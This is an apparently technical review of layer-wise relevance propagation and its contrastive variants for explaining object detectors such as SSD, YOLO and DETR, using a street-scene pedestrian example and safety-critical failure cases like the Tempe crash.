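# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining object detectors in safety-critical settings

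## Object detectors, heatmaps and the safety questions put to them

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a technique for explaining a neural network's output. It starts from one output number, such as the score of a detected pedestrian, and passes that number backward, layer by layer, until every pixel of the image has a share. The shares are shown as colours over the image, forming a heatmap. Contrastive variants also subtract the shares that other classes would have received, so the heatmap shows which pixels support the class "pedestrian" in particular.

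An object detector is a network that finds the objects in an image and returns a bounding box and class scores for each. Carmakers, hospitals and security firms can all use detectors, and a mistake in a car or hospital can injure someone. Most explanation methods, however, were first developed for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. In their survey *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) still describe research on explaining detectors as limited and relatively scarce.

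### What a detector returns

A camera behind a car's windscreen photographs a woman in a dark coat walking over a zebra crossing and a van standing at the kerb. A person would report one pedestrian and one van, but a detector's raw output is much longer.

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that lays 8,732 default boxes of fixed sizes and shapes over a 300 by 300 pixel image. For each box, the network computes one score per class, plus four values that shift the box's centre horizontally and vertically and change its width and height. With 20 object classes, that makes more than 200,000 numbers per image, nearly all of them for boxes containing only background, such as road or sky. Other designs differ mainly in how many candidates they carry forward. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for a 640 by 480 pixel image,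 the one-stage detector RetinaNet scores 163,206 boxes, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN first runs a smaller network that passes on only 1,000 proposals.

Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. A confidence threshold removes every box whose class scores are all below it. There is no correct value for this threshold. Liu and colleagues used 0.01 to measure speed and 0.6 to choose which boxes to draw in their example pictures, while Miller and colleagues used 0.3. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more pedestrians.

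The other filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, since a dozen boxes may all sit on the woman in the coat. It works class by class:

1. Rank the remaining boxes by score.
2. Keep the highest, and delete every lower box that overlaps it too much.
3. Go to the next surviving box and do the same, until none is left.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the best box on the woman is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall. A second box of the same size, 5 pixels to the right, has an overlap of 0.82 with it, so the filter removes the second box. If a man is walking close beside her and his box, also the same size, lies 18 pixels to the right of hers, the overlap is 0.47. The network has detected him, but the filter deletes his box under SSD's limit of 0.45 and keeps it under the more common limit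 of 0.5.

Some current detectors skip the suppression step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) by default uses an output stage trained to give one box per object, and returns at most 300 detections per image. The older path with suppression remains available for users who want the most accuracy. When suppression is used, it runs as ordinary code after the network. A heatmap traces a number inside the network, so it cannot show how suppression used that number.

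### Three questions for one heatmap

A heatmap assigns each pixel a share of one of the detector's outputs. For the box around the woman on the crossing, the detector outputs a pedestrian score, a bicycle score and four position values, and each has its own heatmap. A caption that reads only "explanation of the detection" does not identify which output the heatmap explains.

People put three different questions to such a picture, often without separating them.

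A detector's bounding box shows where an object is, and a heatmap can show which parts of the image the detector used to identify it. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found detectors that drew on image content well outside the box, such as the tap above a sink or the poles beside a pair of skis.

The question of what the output depends on is causal. If removing the stripes would lower the woman's score, then the score depends on the stripes, whatever the heatmap looks like.

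A heatmap cannot settle whether a detector's context reliance, meaning its use of image content outside the object's box, is acceptable, because that depends on where the car will drive. Context reliance is not a fault in itself. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014), a review of pedestrian detectors, found that adding context generally improved the miss rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. It seems sensible for a pedestrian's score to rise a little near a zebra crossing, but it is hazardous if the score drops below the detection threshold when the same person crosses fifty metres further on, where the road is unmarked.

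### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but these terms also apply to image models. It gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

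The same problem can arise in the street scene. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in the training photographs were on crossings, and the detector came to rely on the stripes. It gives the woman a score of 0.91, but replacing the stripes with plain asphalt, without altering her, lowers the score to 0.20. Suppose also that the heatmap for the original score is bright on her head, coat and legs and dark on the road. An engineer who sees it will probably conclude that the detector recognises people by their shape, and move on. The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, and it is harmful because without it the engineer might have tried the retouched photograph.

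A heatmap can also look wrong but be faithful, as one that highlights the stripes would be for this detector. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of a large family of heatmap methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut. They also separate faithfulness from localisation, the degree to which the bright pixels fall inside the object's box or outline. A high localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only if the detector uses the object alone, which is usually in doubt.

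### Four failures and what an explanation should reveal

Four kinds of detector failure matter most for safety. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for sorting detector errors, defines each by overlap with the boxes that human annotators drew.

| Failure | In the street scene | Definition in Bolya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box for the woman | An undetected object that no class or position error accounts for |
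| False alarm | A "pedestrian" box on an empty stretch of kerb | Overlap of at most 0.1 with every annotated object |
| Wrong class | A well-placed box on the woman, labelled "bicycle" | Overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Misplaced box | A "pedestrian" box around her head and shoulders only | Overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |

Their two remaining error types are a box with both the wrong class and a poor position, and a duplicate box that suppression failed to remove. Bolya and colleagues point out that which type matters most depends on the use. A doctor can correct a tumour's outline by hand but needs to know the tumour is there, while a robot arm that grasps slightly off target drops the part. For a car, a missed pedestrian matters most, and average scores are poor at revealing one. *LFA* (2026), a study of error monitoring in automated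 driving, avoids the standard accuracy measure because averaging over classes can mask a single missed object. It instead marks a camera frame as an error if even one object in it has no matching box.

When a detector misses the woman, the engineer wants to know whether the network found nothing in her pixels or found something and lost it later. Miller and colleagues traced the causes of misses in two detectors on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, where Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. In most misses, the network had a well-placed candidate box but scored it as background. This happened in 58.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 77.9% of RetinaNet's. In another 20.0% and 5.9%, respectively, no candidate covered the object. In about 7% of misses for each detector, a correct box had a passing score but suppression deleted it.

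Petsiuk and colleagues argue that methods which work backward through the network cannot explain a missed object, because there is no output to start from. Their own method can, and for a backpack that the detector had missed, it showed the straps as the part that still counted towards "backpack". Their argument seems too strong, though, for anyone who has access to the raw outputs. If the woman has a well-placed candidate with a pedestrian score of 0.12, propagation can start from that score, and by Miller's count most misses are of this sort. The objection does hold where no candidate covers her. Where suppression deleted a good box, a heatmap of that box would look normal, so the engineer should check the suppression log instead.

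The causes of missed detections also vary with the setting. In images from robots underground, 82.8% to 94.6% of misses occurred because the detector scored the object as background. In images of household objects that a person turned in front of a robot, the most common cause was confusion between classes.

A false alarm gives the engineer an output to explain, and the aim is to find the pixels that caused it, such as those showing a bollard or a van's shadow. False alarms matter even when nobody is in the road, because designers may delay braking to guard against them. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had designed the system to hold back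 braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, out of concern about false alarms.

The Tempe system detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classed her as a pedestrian. It classed her as a vehicle, then as "other", alternated between the two, and first classed her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. An engineer would want to know what evidence favoured "vehicle" over "pedestrian", which requires comparing two outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues compute one heatmap for the true class and another for the predicted class, then look at the difference. In one of their images, the detector classed a television as a microwave because of its surroundings. Contrastive LRP is designed to make the same comparison.

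A heatmap could have explained little of the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the distracted operator in the driving seat as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The classifications came from radar and lidar (a laser scanner), not from a camera image. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was. The software also assumed no destination for pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Programmers wrote that in as a rule, so no heatmap of a network would show it, even though it resembles the zebra-crossing failure.

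**Misplaced box.** Explaining the four position values of the surviving box can show which pixels influenced them. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the handle of an umbrella had stretched the box. But the error may have begun in the classifier, which this explanation does not cover. Miller and colleagues found that the part of the network that computes position values caused only 0.1% to 2.5% of misses. Most misses that looked from outside like position errors occurred because the classifier gave a well-placed box a lower score than a worse one.

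### Three families of methods

Gradient methods compute how much the chosen output would change if each pixel, or each unit in some inner layer, changed very slightly. They are fast, usually needing one forward pass and one backward pass. But Eshghi and colleagues note that a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, not contribution, so it can be close to zero for a feature that the score depends on heavily.

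Relevance-passing methods such as LRP also work backward from the output, but they divide up the score itself and pass the portions back layer by layer. They need access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer, so a new architecture may require new rules before these methods can produce a heatmap.

Masking methods hide random parts of the image, run the detector again, and record how the detection changes. They are appealing because they need no access to the network's internals and measure an effect directly, but they are slow. With 5,000 masks per image, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card.

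Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted human experts to be able to check an image classifier's decision, so they split its score among the pixels, with positive shares for evidence that the object was present and negative shares for evidence against. They defined LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly that the total must stay the same from layer to layer, and noted that different algorithms could meet them. This left room for the several propagation rules in use today. They tested LRP on photographs, drawn shapes and handwritten digits, always with classifiers that score the image as a whole. Such a classifier gives a street scene a single "person" score, to which each pedestrian contributes without being scored separately.

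## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains one detected box

A neuron in a detector multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function. LRP reuses those products to share out relevance. Each neuron i receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, calculated as i's output times the connecting weight. zⱼ is the total of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to j. The sum Σ runs over every neuron j that i feeds. The calculation ends with a relevance score for each of a pixel's three colour values, and the software usually adds these three scores together.

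For any neuron j, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1, so j passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives. The formula therefore meets Bach and colleagues' constraint that the total stay constant, which is called conservation. If the woman on the crossing has a raw pedestrian score of 2.3, the shares of all the pixels add up to 2.3. In practice, totals differ somewhat, partly because of the biases. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, counts the bias as one more input, and relevance that goes to it never reaches a pixel. Conservation is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a formula that gave the whole 2.3 to the top-left pixel would satisfy it too.

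### Four propagation rules on one neuron

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which contribute 6 and −2. Their total is 4, and the neuron holds a relevance of 4. The four common propagation rules divide it like this:

| Rule | What it changes in the formula | Share of the +6 input | Share of the −2 input | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | Adds ε to the size of the denominator | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
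| Gamma, with γ = 1 | Multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Positive-weights | Drops negative contributions | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The basic rule can produce very large relevance shares because it divides by the total of the contributions, which may be close to zero. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 total 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 60 and −59. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, show the effect on a small network that reads handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that the basic rule ranked highest corresponded poorly to the digits. They propose dividing by the number of inputs instead of by the total, which avoids most small denominators but keeps conservation only up to a constant factor.

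The epsilon rule handles the same problem by making the denominator larger, but it loses some relevance (0.8 in the example). The added constant, ε, must have the same sign as the total, as in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). Otherwise, a total of −1 plus an ε of 1 would give a denominator of zero. Bermúdez Schettino found that adding a positive ε regardless of the total's sign left the calculation unstable in several cases, and that the heatmap broke down for some images but not others.

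The gamma rule equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-weights rule as γ grows. In the example, γ = 1 makes the contributions count as 12 and −2, so the first input gets 1.2 times the relevance being divided. The positive-weights rule is one setting of the alpha-beta rules, which divide relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Another common setting, α = 2 and β = −1, would give 8 and −4 in the example.

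### Why different layers get different rules

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which changes negative inputs to zero and leaves other inputs unchanged. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that applying the basic rule throughout such a network gives the same heatmap as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. In a deep network, those gradients vary erratically between neighbouring pixels, so the heatmap is speckled.

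Applying the positive-weights rule in every layer gives a smooth heatmap that doesn't distinguish between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas. The rule assigns relevance to whatever excites neurons, and the same edges and fur textures excite neurons for both animals. The network separates the classes largely through negative weights near the output, which the rule ignores.

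The usual remedy is a composite, which assigns rules by position in the network. It uses the basic or epsilon rule near the output to preserve evidence against the class. It uses an alpha-beta or gamma rule in the convolutional layers below, where small cancellations would otherwise build up into noise. One composite that Bermúdez Schettino lists for a classifier sets γ to 0.25 in layers 1 to 16 and ε to 0.25 in layers 17 to 30, and uses the basic rule in later layers.

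The pixel layer needs its own rule. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel contributes nothing whatever its weight, so under the basic rule the woman's dark coat could get no relevance even if the detector depended on it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, avoids this by measuring each pixel relative to the image's mean colour. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use a "flat" rule for the pixel layer, which spreads a neuron's relevance equally over all its inputs.

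They also measured whether composites help. They computed heatmaps for about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC and 50,000 from ImageNet, two collections in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects, and took the share of positive relevance that fell inside the right box. These are the averages for objects whose box covers at most a quarter of the image:

| Rules | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
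|---|---|---|
| Best composite | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Positive-weights rule everywhere | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Same relevance for every pixel | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The gain is clear for small objects but nearly disappears on ImageNet when objects of all sizes are included. In that case, the best composite scored 0.714, the positive-weights rule scored 0.699, and a composite that used the positive-weights rule in its convolutional layers scored 0.690.

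CaffeNet and VGG-16 are classifiers, even though the paper describes its setting as object detection. The measure assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything else with the mean colour. Covering the object lowered the score more, but they concede that both collections contain context biases.

Reusing a composite on a detector also takes some care. Software often assigns rules by layer type, with epsilon for fully connected layers and positive-weights for convolutions. However, YOLO models produce their scores directly from a convolutional layer, as *Explaining YOLO* (2022) describes. Assigning rules by layer type would therefore apply the positive-weights rule throughout and lose the class information, so it seems safer to assign the rules for the last layers by hand.

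Even for classifiers, no single setting is best. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) tried six values of γ in each of four groups of layers of the classifier VGG-13, for 1,296 combinations in all. High values in the layers nearest the pixels reduced noise and improved results on their measures of faithfulness, localisation and conciseness, but otherwise the best combination differed for each measure. How much the heatmap changed with the class depended mostly on γ in the last, fully connected layers.

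### Placing the seed

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, write a detector's output as a table with one row for each candidate box. The seed is a table of the same shape, filled with zeros except for one class score of one box. For the woman on the crossing and a detector with three classes, part of it would look like this:

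| Candidate box | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Van | Four position values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the woman, in the final output | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| On the woman, a deleted duplicate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| On the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The 2.3 is the logit, the raw score before the network squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, where it becomes 0.91. The whole procedure runs as follows:

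1. Run the detector on the image and store the output of every layer.
2. Trace the final box back through suppression to its row in the raw output.
3. Copy the chosen class score into the seed and set everything else to zero.
4. Apply the propagation rules backward to the pixels.

Dreyer and colleagues report a running time on the order of seconds. They also found that a heatmap for one box often looks much like the box itself and so adds little. They therefore used concept relevance propagation, a variant that follows one learned feature at a time.

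The seed leaves out the confidence threshold as well as duplicate removal, so the heatmap for a score of 0.91 is the same whether the system requires 0.3 or 0.95. Some YOLO versions also compute an objectness score for each box, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A seed on "pedestrian" does not explain the objectness score. *Explaining YOLO* uses the gradient method Grad-CAM to compute separate heatmaps for objectness and class, and LRP could produce both heatmaps with two seeds.

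Box position also needs its own seeds, one for each of the four values. These values are harder to interpret than class scores because in SSD each is a shift, and a shift of zero leaves no relevance to pass back. This happens even though strong influences may have cancelled out, with the woman's left arm pulling the box one way and her bag pulling it equally far the other. A gradient method avoids this problem because it measures how the value would change if the input changed. *ODAM* (2023), a gradient method for detectors, shows a separate heatmap for each output of a detection.

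### Examining a missed pedestrian

If the detector missed the woman because her candidate box scored only 0.12, the engineer finds the raw candidates that overlap her annotated box by at least half and picks the one with the highest pedestrian score. The engineer then starts relevance propagation from that score, as if the box had passed the detection threshold.

Relevance can come out with the wrong sign when the logit is negative. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a logit of about −2. Suppose one input to the last layer contributed 1 towards "pedestrian" and another contributed −3. With −2 as the seed, the basic rule correctly returns 1 and −3. The positive-weights rule assigns the whole −2 to the first input, so the only evidence for a pedestrian appears as evidence against one. Seeding with +1 instead of −2 does not help, because the basic rule then returns −0.5 and 1.5, with both signs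 reversed. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn of this inversion wherever a rule assumes positive values and the output is negative.

If the relevance signs are correct, the heatmap may show positive relevance on her legs and negative relevance on a railing that crosses her body. That would suggest retouching the railing as a test. But LRP divides up only what the network computed. If a neuron that normally responds to a human outline output zero for the dark coat, it contributed nothing and receives no relevance. The heatmap then shows no relevance where the failure happened, and the engineer has to compare it with the heatmap of a similar pedestrian whom the detector found.

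If a two-stage detector discards every proposal near the woman, its second stage computes no pedestrian score to seed. The engineer could still seed the first stage's score for a default box at her position. That heatmap would help explain why the proposal ranked too low, but the score measures whether the box contains any object, not specifically a pedestrian. Seeding a candidate that covers only a corner of her coat would be worse, because its low pedestrian score may be correct for that box.

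### Fitting the rules to a modern detector

The formula assumes that a network is a chain of weighted sums with simple activations between them. Detectors contain several other parts, and the engineer has to decide how to propagate relevance through each one.

Batch normalisation is the most common. During training it keeps the outputs of a layer in a stable range, and afterwards it subtracts a fixed mean μ, divides by a fixed spread s, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift h. Since all four are constants by then, they can merge into the convolution before it. If that convolution has weight w and bias b, the merged one has:

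new weight = (g / s) · w

new bias = (g / s) · (b − μ) + h

With w = 2, b = 0, μ = 3, s = 2, g = 1 and h = 0.5, an input of 5 becomes 10 after the convolution and 4 after normalisation. The merged layer has weight 1 and bias −1, so it also turns 5 into 4. Merging therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the relevance. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that some earlier work skipped normalisation when propagating relevance backwards. If the output has a relevance of 4, that method assigns 4 to the input, whereas the basic rule applied to the merged layer assigns 5 to the input and −1 to the bias.

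Restructuring a network in this way, without changing what it computes, is called canonisation. It is needed because LRP can give very different heatmaps for two implementations of the same function. Pahde and colleagues measured its effect on four classifiers by blurring the most relevant regions first and averaging the drop in the score, where a larger drop suggests a more faithful heatmap. With a composite of epsilon and positive-weights rules, the average drop rose from 0.26 to 0.33 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.36 to 0.39 for VGG-16, and stayed at 0.30 for ResNet-18. It fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0 with the α = 2 rule, and they attribute this to a poor choice of rule for that network. Canonisation therefore seems worth doing for consistency, but it does not guarantee a more faithful heatmap.

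A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. The same proportional formula divides relevance between the two routes. If the skip route supplied 4 and the block 1, they receive 80% and 20% of the relevance. If they supplied 4 and −3.9, the denominator is again small, at 0.1, and even Nyiri and Gibaru's method has to divide here. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of LRP designed to maintain conservation in ResNet, a network family made of such blocks.

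Software can also miss the addition in a skip connection. According to its *Getting started* guide, the LRP library Zennit replaces the gradients of modules, the building blocks of the PyTorch programming framework, so every operation, including the activations, has to be a module. Programmers often write the addition as a plain plus sign instead. Pahde and colleagues needed an extra conversion step so that Zennit could detect the skip connections.

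Most detectors also predict from feature maps at several scales, using fine maps for distant pedestrians and coarse ones for a nearby van. A common design enlarges a coarse map and stacks it on a finer one. The backward pass returns each stacked channel's relevance to the map it came from, then sums the relevance of each coarse cell's copies in the original cell. These steps conserve total relevance, but a coarse cell draws on a wide patch of the image, so some relevance can land on the road around the woman. If the lower layers use the flat rule, relevance can land there even where the pixels had no effect, and an engineer could easily mistake this for the detector relying on context.

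SiLU, the activation in YOLOv5 and several later detectors, causes a less obvious problem. It multiplies a neuron's total by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the total. Unlike ReLU it can be slightly negative, down to about −0.28. The positive-weights rule takes its name from networks in which all inputs are zero or above, so that a positive weight and a positive contribution are the same thing. With SiLU they are not. Consider a neuron with a relevance of 1 and these inputs:

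| Input | Weight | Contribution | Share if the code keeps positive contributions | Share if the code keeps positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

With ReLU, the two versions of the code would always agree. Here, one of them drops an input that supplied half of the positive evidence and produces a negative share, which the rule is meant to exclude. Selecting by contribution is sounder. The gamma rule has the same weakness, because it strengthens positive weights regardless of the input's sign.

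Relevance must also pass through the activation function. As *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* in the LXT documentation explains, LXT, an LRP library for transformers, replaces the gradient of SiLU with the ratio of its output to its input. For an input of 2, SiLU outputs 1.76, so the ratio is 0.88. When the library later multiplies by the input, the relevance is unchanged, whereas the true gradient would have altered the total.

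### Implementations for YOLO

Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis (2022), in *Heatmap-based explanation of YOLOv5 object detection with layer-wise relevance propagation*, adapted LRP to YOLOv5. They aimed to produce a heatmap of the input's relevance to the output class, localised within an estimate of the bounding box, and presented their code design as a way to control propagation through complex modular networks. They describe the results as visually informative and meaningful in the abstract, which includes no measurement of faithfulness or localisation. The work is useful in showing that the method runs on a full detector, but it provides little evidence that the heatmaps are right.

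In *easy-explain*, Theocharis describes a public Python package that applies layer-wise relevance propagation to YOLOv8. He adapted the code from an existing repository, which he does not name, after finding no suitable package. The user supplies an image, a class name such as "traffic light", and settings for power, epsilon and an optional contrastive mode.

The call in Theocharis's example names a class but no box. If a man stood beside the woman, "pedestrian" would not identify which of them the heatmap explains, so an engineer who needs a heatmap of one detection should check how the code builds its seed. The example also sets epsilon to 1. If that number is added to the denominator, as in the epsilon rule, it removes a fifth of the relevance from a neuron whose contributions total 4, and a larger share from one with a smaller total. Theocharis shows pictures of a traffic light and a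 zebra but reports no test.

### Detection transformers

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes DETR, the detection transformer, as a network with a fixed set of object queries, which are learned lists of numbers. An encoder first processes the image as a grid of patches. A decoder then combines each query with information from the patches and turns it into one box with class scores. Training matches every annotated object to a single query. DETR uses neither default boxes nor non-maximum suppression.

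Seeding hardly changes, except that the row in the output table now belongs to a query. Duplicate removal now happens inside the network, because the queries exchange information in the decoder and compete for objects. Relevance can therefore, in principle, be traced through the step that stops two boxes from landing on the woman.

The attention layer is the difficult part. For each query, it computes a weight for every patch by comparing the query with a description of the patch (its key), scales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them to average the patches' contents (their values). An ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training, but attention weights depend on the image, so both the weights and the values they multiply need an explanation.

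One solution treats the attention weights as constants. Suppose the woman's query puts a weight of 0.7 on a patch with her legs and 0.3 on a patch of zebra stripes, and both patches carry a value of 2. The output is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2, so a relevance of 2 splits into 1.4 for the legs and 0.6 for the stripes. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* uses this approach on a vision transformer and reports much better conservation than with a rule that also sends relevance through the weights. However, the heatmap does not show why the weight on her legs is 0.7. If the stripes had shifted the query towards her legs in an earlier layer, they would get no relevance for that influence, which could be what matters in the zebra-crossing failure.

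Transformers also normalise each patch by its own mean and spread. These values change with every image, so engineers cannot fold the normalisation into a neighbouring layer as they can with batch normalisation. The animal study passes relevance unchanged through these normalisation layers and through the activation function.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, take another route and apply it to DETR. Their method works through the attention layers in forward order:

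1. Multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to it, set negative results to zero, and average over the layer's parallel attention heads.
2. Keep a table of how much each patch draws on each other patch. It starts with every patch drawing only on itself, and each encoder layer adds its own weights multiplied by the table so far.
3. Do the same for the queries in the decoder.
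4. Keep a third table, from queries to patches, which starts at zero. Each time the queries gather information from the image, add those weights, combined with the other two tables. When queries exchange information, pass on what they had already gathered.
5. Read the row for the query that produced the woman's box. It holds one relevance value per patch.

This method is related to LRP but is not the same. An earlier version by the same team used LRP values inside the attention layers, and Eshghi and colleagues note that it aimed to preserve total relevance. The 2021 version replaces those values with the raw attention weights, which makes it easier to implement. Its values are not shares of the score, and it cannot show evidence against a pedestrian because it sets negative results to zero.

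In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) follow a query through several decoder layers and fuse its attention weights over the image into one heatmap, without a backward pass. On three sets of photographs, including street scenes, they report scores comparable to or better than those of gradient and masking methods, with much less computation. The method also works on newer DETR variants in which a query samples only a few points on each feature map. They optionally retrain the detector to concentrate its attention, but the heatmap then describes the retrained detector, not the original.

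Attention weights show where a query gathered information, but Eshghi and colleagues caution that this is not automatically an explanation. *ODAM* found that the attention in DETR's decoder concentrates at the object's extremities, along the edges of the predicted box, which suggests that much of it is used to place the box. A more basic limit for safety work is that a query has one set of attention weights for all its outputs. If DETR labelled the woman "bicycle", a heatmap made only from those weights would be identical for "bicycle" and "pedestrian".

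## What the contrastive variants subtract and what they add

Plain LRP can have a similar weakness. With some propagation rules, changing the class in the seed hardly changes the heatmap. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran the classifier VGG-16 on photographs that contain both zebras and elephants. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals. They also ran three classifiers on other photographs and drew four heatmaps for each photograph, one for each of the top three classes and one for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. All four were almost identical.

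Heatmaps for different classes can also look alike in a detector. *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues, 2019) compares heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" on a photograph in which SSD had found a dog, and the two hardly differ. If a detector labels a woman on a crossing "bicycle", an engineer learns little about the mistake from "bicycle" and "pedestrian" heatmaps that look the same.

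Both teams had used the positive-weights rule in almost every layer, which loses the class information. Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity between heatmaps for different classes to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. Two remedies are a composite, which applies different rules to different layers, and contrastive LRP.

### Three methods and their seeds

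Gu and colleagues call their method CLRP. It computes one heatmap for the target class and another for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra", and keeps the positive part of the difference:

R(CLRP) = max(0, R(target) − R(opposite))

The contrastive variants model the opposite concept in two ways. The equal-weights form uses all the other classes. With N classes and a target score of S, each of the other N − 1 classes gets −S / (N − 1). For the woman on the crossing, with a raw pedestrian score of 2.3 and three classes, the seed would be 2.3 for "pedestrian" and −1.15 each for "bicycle" and "van".

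The negated-weights form makes a copy of the target's output neuron and reverses the sign of every weight that leads into it, so it doesn't use the other classes. Under the positive-weights rule, the original neuron passes relevance to the hidden neurons that raise the target's score, and the copy passes relevance to those that lower it. Suppose two hidden neurons contribute 6 and −2 to the score, and the original and the copy each start with a relevance of 4. The original gives the hidden neurons 4 and 0, and the copy gives them 0 and 4. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves 4 and −4.

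Gu and colleagues took the reversed copy from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which used one to represent "non-elephant". Gu and colleagues use only this form to explain neurons inside the network, because there are no other classes to subtract there. In VGG-16, the two forms located objects about equally well, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the forms are equivalent. The calculations still differ, and a detector with only one class can use only the reversed copy.

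Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal weights. They draw a small network in which one hidden neuron matters most to the target class but also feeds two other classes. Equal penalties from those two reduce its relevance to zero, and the relevance ends up on the wrong input. They therefore weight each class by its predicted probability. Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Their seed is the gradient of the target's probability, p(t), with respect to each raw score:

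- target class: p(t) · (1 − p(t))
- any other class n: −p(t) · p(n)

Dividing every value by p(t) · (1 − p(t)) gives the target a seed of 1 and every other class n a seed of −p(n) / (1 − p(t)). The size of each negative seed is that class's share of the non-target probability. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant and the target is "zebra", "elephant" receives most of the subtraction and "teapot" almost none. With equal weights, each of ImageNet's 999 non-target classes would receive about 0.1% of it.

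*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a related proposal and agrees that a backward pass from the probability gives a weighted contrast. It adds that such a method will obviously do well when the test measures the same probability. Iwana and colleagues' masking test measured that probability, which is a reason to discount part of the advantage over CLRP that the test showed.

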